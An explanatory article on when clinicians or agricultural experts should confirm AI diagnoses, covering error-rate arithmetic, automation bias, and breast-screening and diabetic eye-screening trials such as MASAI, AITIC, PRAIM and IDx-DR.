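# Professional confirmation of AI diagnoses in medicine and agriculture

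## What it means for a professional to confirm a machine's diagnosis

Professional confirmation is the review of a machine's diagnosis or advice by a qualified person who can change it before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, screening programmes and farm advisory services now use software that produces a preliminary diagnosis from an X-ray, a list of symptoms or a photograph of a diseased leaf. Many of these organisations expect a clinician or an agricultural expert to make the final decision. Whether this review prevents harm depends on how often the machine is wrong, how the reviewer responds to its right and wrong answers, and what the review costs. There is far more trial evidence on this question from medicine than from agriculture.

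A program analyzes a patient's chest X-ray at a district clinic and reports probable tuberculosis. If the report is wrong, the patient may start months of unnecessary drugs. If the program had wrongly reported a clear X-ray, the patient would have gone home untreated and infectious. Elsewhere, a farmer photographs a spotted tomato leaf, and a phone app reports late blight, a disease that can ruin a field quickly, and recommends a fungicide. Who must look at the X-ray before treatment starts, and who must look at the leaf before the farmer buys the spray? The clinic may have a doctor or nurse, but the farmer may depend on an extension agent, a field adviser usually employed by government, who may not visit the village for weeks.

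### Who looks, and when

The clinician can read the X-ray and write down a finding before running the program as a check, which makes every disagreement visible. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements by outcome: a person who was right may keep their answer or accept the wrong advice, and a person who was wrong may accept or reject the correction. Strictly speaking, the machine here confirms the clinician's diagnosis. The arrangement saves no labour, because the clinician still makes a full diagnosis in every case.

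In decision support, the software advises a professional, who makes the decision. This is what most people mean by a "human in the loop". *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an arrangement in which clinicians validate, refine or override the algorithm's recommendations. The professional sees the machine's answer before forming an independent one, which makes the work faster and also makes it easier to agree.

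A clinic with more X-rays than its staff can read may ask them to review only the cases that the software flags. This is often a form of triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide who is seen, how soon and by whom. No one then checks the unflagged cases, so reviewers can't catch errors in them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for American food-assistance payments. When the simulated software detected fewer of the errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, while 25 reached it by also keeping some ordinary review of unflagged cases, which could find errors the software had missed.

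The machine may also act first, and staff then review a sample of its actions. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this "human-on-the-loop". This kind of audit helps an individual patient only if someone finds the error while it can still be reversed. Its main use is to reveal that a system is failing across many cases, which a clinician looking at one patient at a time could not easily notice.

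Finally, a machine result that someone acts on without a professional reviewing the case is an autonomous diagnosis. This happens when a licensed device refers patients by itself or a farmer sprays based only on an app's diagnosis. It also happens with every unflagged case in a clinic that reviews only flagged ones.

An organisation can have a reviewer on paper even when hardly any review takes place. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a clinician can satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what an institution has to settle before review means much: who reviews, when, with what information and room for independent judgment, with what authority to reverse the decision, and how the reviewer records it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping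 an Eye on AI*, hold that the reviewer must understand when to intervene and have the power to do so. Without that power, they warn, oversight creates an illusion of control and leaves someone responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Legal definitions of oversight vary, and some require less than this.

### How often a positive result is right

A diagnostic test can be wrong in two directions, so a single accuracy figure conceals a good deal. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that a test detects. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it correctly clears. Suppose both are 90%, and the disease is present in 1% of the people or plants tested. Out of 1,000 tests:

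| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Negative result | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. This value falls when the disease is rare. In a group where 20% have the disease, the value for the same test is about 69%. A program that performs well among patients whom doctors already suspect of having tuberculosis can therefore produce mostly false alarms when a health service runs it on everyone who walks in. Similarly, an app will seem more accurate when farmers use it only on sick plants than in a routine survey of healthy fields.

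Of the 892 negative results, 891 are correct, so a reviewer checking them is looking for a single error. Most of the positive results, by contrast, are wrong.

### When review removes errors

Let *e* be the machine's error rate. A reviewer puts right some share of the wrong outputs, the correction rate *c*, and changes some share of the correct outputs to wrong ones, the wrongful override rate *o*. Two groups of errors remain after the review. One consists of machine errors that the reviewer let through, *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases. The other consists of errors that the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*) × *o*. Their sum is smaller than the original *e* only when

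*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*.

In words, the reviewer must repair more cases than the reviewer spoils. The correct outputs usually outnumber the wrong ones by a wide margin, so a small wrongful override rate can cancel a large correction rate. Here is what happens to 1,000 cases when the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers:

| Machine error rate | Errors before review | Errors let through | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
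|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | about 20 | about 30 |

The same reviewer, working equally well, reduces a mediocre machine's errors by a third but increases a good machine's errors by half. Review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate, *e*, is above *o* / (*c* + *o*), which is about 3.8% here.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives the accuracy of reviewed work as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the machine's error rate and *q* is the chance that the human corrects an error. Because this formula leaves out *o*, review can never lower accuracy in it. The simplification suits the paper's subject, how to pay reviewers, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to have reviewers at all.

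Wrongful overrides can be common. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, a wrongful override rate of about 28% and a correction rate of about 39%. Their decisions to accept or override the advice were right in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always accepted it. This is one experiment with an unusually high rate of wrongful overrides, and clinicians may do better. Researchers have measured clinicians' correction rates by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

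*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining human and machine judgments can guarantee that the two together do better than either alone. The theorem covers rules that turn several parties' probability estimates into a yes or a no. If such a rule never does worse than the least accurate party under any circumstances, it must in effect always defer to the same party, except when that party is exactly undecided or another is completely certain. Human and machine may still often do better together, as Olawade and colleagues and many others believe, but any gains in a particular clinic have to be measured there.

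The correction rate and the wrongful override rate also tend to move together. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a signal-detection problem, the framework psychologists use for people who must pick out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer has some ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and separately some level of suspicion at which he or she intervenes. The ability is

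*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*o*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the reviewer in the table, *d′* is about 2.05. (For the participants in the advice experiment, taken together, it comes to roughly 0.3, and more detailed displays changed how often they followed the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.)

A more suspicious reviewer with the same *d′* might correct 70% of errors and spoil 6.3% of correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, this leaves about 87 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 68 for the less suspicious reviewer, even though the more suspicious one caught more of the machine's mistakes. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who intervened only when nearly sure, correcting 30% of errors and spoiling 0.5% of correct outputs, would leave about 19 errors, slightly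 fewer than the machine's own 20. So reviewing a very accurate machine need not make things worse, but reviewers have to intervene rarely, which they are unlikely to do unless someone tells them how accurate the machine is. A manager who counts only the errors caught will encourage them to intervene more often.

### Harm, delay and the choice of cases to confirm

Counting errors treats a missed tuberculosis case and an unnecessary second X-ray as equals. To put the harm back in, weight each side of the rule and charge for the reviewer's time. Review is then worth having when

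Having a professional check a machine's diagnoses is worthwhile when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected harm caused plus the cost of review: *e* × *c* × (harm avoided per correction) > (1 − *e*) × *o* × (harm caused per wrongful override) + cost of reviewing one case. Here *e* is the share of the machine's diagnoses that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the professional corrects, and *o* is the share of correct diagnoses that the professional wrongly overrides.

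The last term includes the time spent waiting for the review. A doctor's second look may delay treatment by ten minutes, but an extension agent's visit may come after the blight has spread across the field, when even a perfect review would be too late to help.

The machine's positive and negative results have very different error rates, so it makes sense to apply the rule to them separately. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests at 1% prevalence, we assume for simplicity that the reviewer corrects 50% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs in both groups. Reviewing only the 108 positives removes about 50 false alarms and wrongly clears, on average, 0.18 of the 9 real cases, so total errors fall from 100 to about 51. Reviewing all 1,000 results takes about nine times the work and leaves 68 errors, because reviewing the negatives adds about 18 false alarms and has only a 50% chance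 of catching the one missed case.

That conclusion can change once the harm of each kind of error is considered. Ignoring labour costs, reviewing the negatives is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about 36 times as harmful as a false alarm, which may well be true for a deadly but treatable disease. Confirming only the negatives makes sense when patients with a negative result are sent home, while a positive result leads to a cheap and harmless next step, such as a second test that will expose most false alarms anyway. Confirming only the positives makes sense when acting on a positive means surgery, toxic drugs or uprooting a crop.

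A third possibility is to confirm only uncertain cases, where the software's score is close to its cut-off. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows how to choose this range of scores for a given number of reviews, assuming that the software's stated probabilities are accurate and that human reviewers are always right. Both assumptions are optimistic, because no one reviews a wrong diagnosis if its score is far from the cut-off, and people may be poor judges of the cases they do review. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers selected 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

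Once a machine is accurate enough, checking its answers takes more time than it saves, even if reviewers never spoil a correct one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the threshold for office work by dividing the average time it takes to find an error that is present by the extra time the error takes to deal with if it escapes. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with once it has got through, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, and checking is worthwhile only when the machine's error rate is higher. A missed medical error usually does far more harm than the loss of ten hours, which lowers the threshold, although wrongful overrides, which the model omits, raise it.

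It takes many cases to establish that a machine has crossed the threshold. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some tolerated level, an auditor needs a run of consecutive error-free cases roughly equal to 3 divided by that level. That is 352 cases in Lijo's example, and about 30,000 if the tolerated rate is one in 10,000. A clinic may therefore have to keep confirming diagnoses for a long time before it knows whether it can stop.

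### Automation bias and deskilling

The worked examples held the correction rate at 50% whatever the machine's accuracy, but real reviewers are less consistent. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves every diagnosis, and the correction rate and the wrongful override rate both fall to zero. The patient then waits for a review that leaves all the machine's errors in place.

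The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. As cockpits gained computers that navigated and diagnosed faults, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights to study what they called automation bias, relying on automated cues instead of vigilantly searching and checking. They distinguished errors of omission, where a pilot misses a problem because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, where a pilot follows a wrong instruction from the system. A clinician can make an error of omission by overlooking a tumour that the software did not mark, or an error of commission by treating a disease that it wrongly reported.

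*Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka that shows why automation bias is hard to weigh. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6 events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Automation bias can therefore coexist with a net benefit, which a study that looks only at the machine's failures will miss.

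The effort needed to correct a machine and the professional's attitude to AI both affect the strength of a confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

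*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so the correction rate may fall as the machine improves and its errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to keep them attentive grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero, because a reviewer who does nothing is nearly always right. They propose planting cases with known machine errors among the ordinary ones and paying a bonus for catching them. Planted cases also allow an employer to measure the correction rate. A count of overrides is not enough to measure it, because a reviewer who changes almost nothing may be inattentive or may be working with an excellent machine.

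Deskilling is a decline in what a professional can do unaided after regular use of a machine. Unlike automation bias, it remains when the machine is switched off. In aviation, Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported a study in which pilots who relied heavily on automation risked losing the thinking skills they needed for unexpected situations. In medicine, the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy. If reviewers lose skill, they become worse at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, so a clinic could not assume that a correction rate measured in the first year still held in the fifth.

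## Breast screening trials in Sweden and Spain

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. This practice, called double reading, had one professional checking another's work long before software was available to help. If a reader is suspicious or unsure, radiologists may look at the images again in a consensus meeting. The programme then either clears the woman or recalls her for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

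Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the second reading finds few extra cancers for the work involved. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings.

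Even two readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. When radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms, they see highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases. The interval cancer rate matters in any trial of a cheaper way of reading mammograms, because a programme could find many slow-growing tumours and still miss the dangerous ones.

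### How a score decides who reads

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång and colleagues reported what the radiologists found among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

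| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists saw the score before they read the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but readers were to look at the images without the marks first. The researchers wanted the score to bias the readers, expecting them to be less suspicious of low-scoring examinations, which would reduce false alarms, and more suspicious of high-scoring ones, which would reduce misses. In signal-detection terms, the score adjusts a reader's threshold for intervening to the probability of cancer.

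A score of 10 was still a poor diagnosis by itself, since only about one in 14 of these women had a cancer that the radiologists found. Under the trial's instructions, readers were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive. Of 490 such women in the interim analysis, they recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised the AI group's recalls by about a third. Some of those 301 may have had cancers that appeared later, so some of the overrides may have been wrong. But the radiologists were clearly doing more than approving the software's output, although false suggestions on mammograms have misled radiologists in experiments.

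### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden and analysed 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a 29% higher rate. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, or 44% fewer with AI. Recalls were 8% more frequent with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

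Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main result a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

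MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, because the top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, and it would have failed with a margin of 10%.

The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which comes from The Lancet, nevertheless presents the result as a 12% reduction, based on 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. That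 is about two fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, with a plausible range from seven fewer to three more.

The choice of margin is partly a value judgment. Lång and colleagues set it by weighing interval cancers against reading workload. The margin was 20% of the double-reading group's rate, or about 3.5 interval cancers per 10,000 women, so they were willing to accept an increase of up to that size to save radiologists' time. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably reject that trade-off.

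The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but screen-detected and interval cancers together total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance aside, the other 65 would have come to light later or never. Any that would never have come to light were overdiagnosed, and the women had treatment they did not need. Sensitivity does not distinguish between these possibilities, because an overdiagnosed tumour counts as a successful detection.

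Hernström and colleagues report some evidence against overdiagnosis. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and each group had only three cases of the lowest-grade in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez points out that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

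MASAI simultaneously removed most second readings, gave the remaining readers a score, and marked suspicious areas for them, so we also cannot tell how much each change contributed. The detection advantage grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest this may be because radiologists learned to use the system and perhaps came to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn, however, that evidence of safety might lead to over-reliance.

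The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government funded the trial. Kristina Lång, who led it, has sat on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers. Another author heads the Norwegian screening programme, which belongs to a cancer registry that has a research agreement with ScreenPoint. In *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the results might not apply to other machines, other countries or less experienced readers.

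### Clearing mammograms with no reader in Córdoba

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, used the same version of Transpara but tested leaving low-risk mammograms unread. In its AI strategy, examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist's review, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. This protocol was therefore less cautious than MASAI's for the lowest scores but more cautious for scores of 8 and 9, which got two readers instead of one.

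The trial had a paired design, in which all 31,301 women's examinations went through both the AI strategy and ordinary double reading, and the researchers compared what each would have found. No woman depended on the software alone, because two radiologists read every mammogram.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval lies above the 5% non-inferiority margin, so the strategy failed the test because recalls rose more than the researchers had been prepared to accept, not because the trial was too small to settle the matter. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

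Most of the change came from ordinary digital mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. Detection and recall rates stayed about the same in the 13,968 women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several angles.

The software cleared 19,917 examinations. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast*, ordinary double reading found cancer in 11 of these women, or about one in 1,800. Nine of the 11 had been examined with tomosynthesis, the technique that avoided extra recalls. If the cleared examinations split between the two techniques as the workload figures imply, the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. These counts are small, and tomosynthesis may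 have let the human readers see cancers that they would have missed on a mammogram.

The vendor's account of the trial, ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), compares these 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. The comparison is unequal because the 11 are only some of the cancers that the AI strategy missed. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 54 found only by the AI strategy and 24 found only by double reading. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations that nobody read and 13 were missed at the AI strategy's reading stage. The AI strategy still did better when all 24 are counted against the 54 that double reading missed.

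The 54 additional cancers were all in examinations that radiologists read with AI support, so the increase is not evidence that removing the reader from low-risk examinations helped. A programme that gave radiologists the same support and also had someone read the low-risk examinations might have found up to 11 more cancers than the AI strategy did.

The paired design could not measure interval cancers for each strategy. Doctors investigated every woman recalled under either strategy, so nobody could observe what would have happened if she had been sent home on the software's result. The count of 11 cancers also excludes any in the cleared group that double reading missed too. MASAI's interval cancer result therefore cannot be used to show that AITIC's way of working is safe.

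The AITIC researchers had ties to the vendor, ScreenPoint. One of them, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, also wrote a paper with the Swedish team, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), and his place in its author list corresponds to a ScreenPoint affiliation. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the Córdoba group, also lists ScreenPoint among its affiliations. These ties are a reason to want a trial from a group without them, though they do not invalidate the counts.

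### Both designs for 10,000 women

The figures in this table are the trials' published counts scaled to 10,000 women, except for AITIC's recall figures, which are calculated from its published rates of 4.8% and 5.5%.

| Per 10,000 women | MASAI, double reading | MASAI, with AI | AITIC, double reading | AITIC, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 20,747 | 11,547 | 20,000 | 7,274 |
| Examinations with no reader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,363 |
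| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
| Women recalled | 194 | 209 | 480 | 550 |

Comparing the columns within each trial is safer than comparing them across trials. MASAI's readings include those at consensus meetings, and AITIC's do not. Córdoba recalled more than twice as many women as the Swedish sites even without AI, and its programme started at age 50 instead of 40.

In MASAI, the AI group had 9,200 fewer readings, 14 more cancers found and 15 more women recalled. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so this would save about 184 hours. In AITIC, there were 12,726 fewer readings, with 10 more cancers found and 70 more women recalled.

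The two trials also allow a rough estimate of how many cancers the last human reader of low-risk mammograms finds. The 11 known cancers in AITIC's cleared group come to 3.5 per 10,000 women screened. ScreenPoint reports that in 91% of these cases, or ten of the 11, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer. A single reader would therefore probably have found about six, or about two per 10,000 women screened, in some 6,400 readings. MASAI's interim figures for scores 1 to 7 are similar, at 1.5 cancers in about 7,600 readings. At 50 readings an hour, finding each of these cancers takes a radiologist between 65 and 100 hours. On the same assumption, the second reading in ordinary double reading takes about 45 hours per extra cancer.

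Whether 65 to 100 hours is too much depends on what the radiologists would otherwise do. Where women wait weeks for a biopsy, the time may well do more good if spent on biopsies. The estimate also leaves out the healthy women whom a reader of low-risk examinations would recall, and anything the reader knows beyond the image. In MASAI's interim analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls from the single-reader group followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that cleared mammograms automatically would need another way to identify those women.

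### Germany's experience and the rules on automatic clearing

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a much larger study in Germany. In it, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened about 462,000 women and chose when to use a program made by the Berlin company Vara, with which at least one author is affiliated. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar.

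The study was observational, and the radiologists' choices seriously biased the comparison. Some used the AI viewer for examinations already tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted the examinations to correct for this. The results held up in several checks, but they are weaker evidence than those of a randomised trial.

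Radiologists still read the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In AITIC, by contrast, recalls rose. PRAIM's scenario doesn't include interval cancers either.

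Readers in the comparison group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have called normal, a rate nearly twice as high as in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the difference, since radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. The way they chose which examinations to read with the viewer could also explain it. If automation bias was the cause, attentive readers would have found more than the 20 cancers detected in the AI group.

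Regulators have begun to allow individual products to clear mammograms automatically. In March 2026, ScreenPoint stated that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European CE certificate covered autonomous use, so AITIC tested the program in a role for which ScreenPoint could not sell it. On September 2, 2026, Vara announced that its system had received a CE certificate for clearing some mammograms without a radiologist (TechRepublic, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, 2026). Autonomous eye screening for people with diabetes was already in use by then.

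A CE certificate allows a company to market a device in the European Union for a stated purpose, but it does not oblige a screening programme to use the device that way. The German programme required two independent radiologists when PRAIM took place. In *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Radiology Business quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues as saying that a programme should have automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before its radiologists stop reading low-risk examinations.

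The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from its usual review before sale, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. One of its reasons is that a physician reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the software's alarm is true or false, so physician review does not guarantee that anyone will notice an error.

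*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the next large trial, a British study of 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. The study is testing whether software can replace the second radiologist while keeping the first.

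## Eye screening and prescription renewals without a clinician's sign-off

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have their eyes examined regularly, but many never do. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells it as LumineticsCore. Regulators first let software clear mammograms without a human reader eight years later.

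### From photograph to referral

A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each retina with a specified camera and uploads them. The program first checks whether the photographs are usable. If they aren't, the staff member tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A positive result means more than mild retinopathy, and the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Patients with a negative result should return for another screening in 12 months. If the photographs remain unusable, the patient also needs an examination by a specialist.

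The specialist examines patients with positive results before treating them, so these patients still get professional confirmation. No clinician looks at the photographs of patients with negative results.

The FDA had evidence about both groups before it authorised the device. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these to decide who had the disease. The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the minimums set in advance. It could not grade the photographs of 3.9% of the people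 whose eyes the reading centre could grade. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial.

Those percentages include a correction for the trial's deliberate recruitment of people at higher risk. The FDA published the uncorrected counts:

| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative result | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

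About 27% of the positive results were wrong, compared with 4% of the negative ones, so the specialists spend their time on the group with most of the errors. The 25 people the program missed depend on the next screening. That is a reasonable safeguard for a disease that usually takes years to progress, provided they return and the program does not miss the same signs again.

### Results in ordinary clinics

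A referral helps only if the patient keeps the appointment. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Dow et al., 2023) covers 279 patients in the San Francisco Bay Area who had positive results from IDx-DR. Within 90 days, 69.2% had seen an ophthalmologist. The other three in ten had a machine's diagnosis that nobody had confirmed or treated. Patients who got an IDx-DR result within two days were about three times as likely to attend the university's own eye clinic as patients who waited up to a week for a human reader (35.5% against 12.0%). The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

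The program has also led to eye examinations for patients who would otherwise have gone without one. In the *ACCESS* trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21, younger than the FDA's authorisation allows. Everyone offered the program at a diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. Among adults at Johns Hopkins, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) found that testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the program than at those that did not. Among Black patients, testing rose by 12.2 points at clinics that adopted the program and fell slightly at the others.

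IDx-DR's accuracy is less certain outside its pivotal trial. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested it in a Dutch diabetes program and found a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. A screening program's measured error rate therefore depends partly on where graders draw the line between mild disease and disease that needs a referral.

### Google's program in Thai clinics

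Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes when Google began testing its own retinopathy program there. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who took up to ten weeks to answer. The program had a sensitivity of 97% on stored photographs from Thai patients, compared with 74% for the human graders.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what researchers observed when 11 clinics started to use the program. The program rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Google's developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid misdiagnoses, but few clinics had a room that staff could make dark enough for good photographs. Some nurses were annoyed when the program rejected a slightly blurred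 picture in which they could see the retina well enough themselves. Slow internet connections made each upload take a minute or more, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened in a day from about 200 to 100.

The study's rules required nurses to refer patients with ungradable images to a specialist. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay, even though their eyes might be healthy, so some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. The researchers changed the protocol so that a specialist reviewed the images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel, which in effect restored professional confirmation for the cases the machine could not grade.

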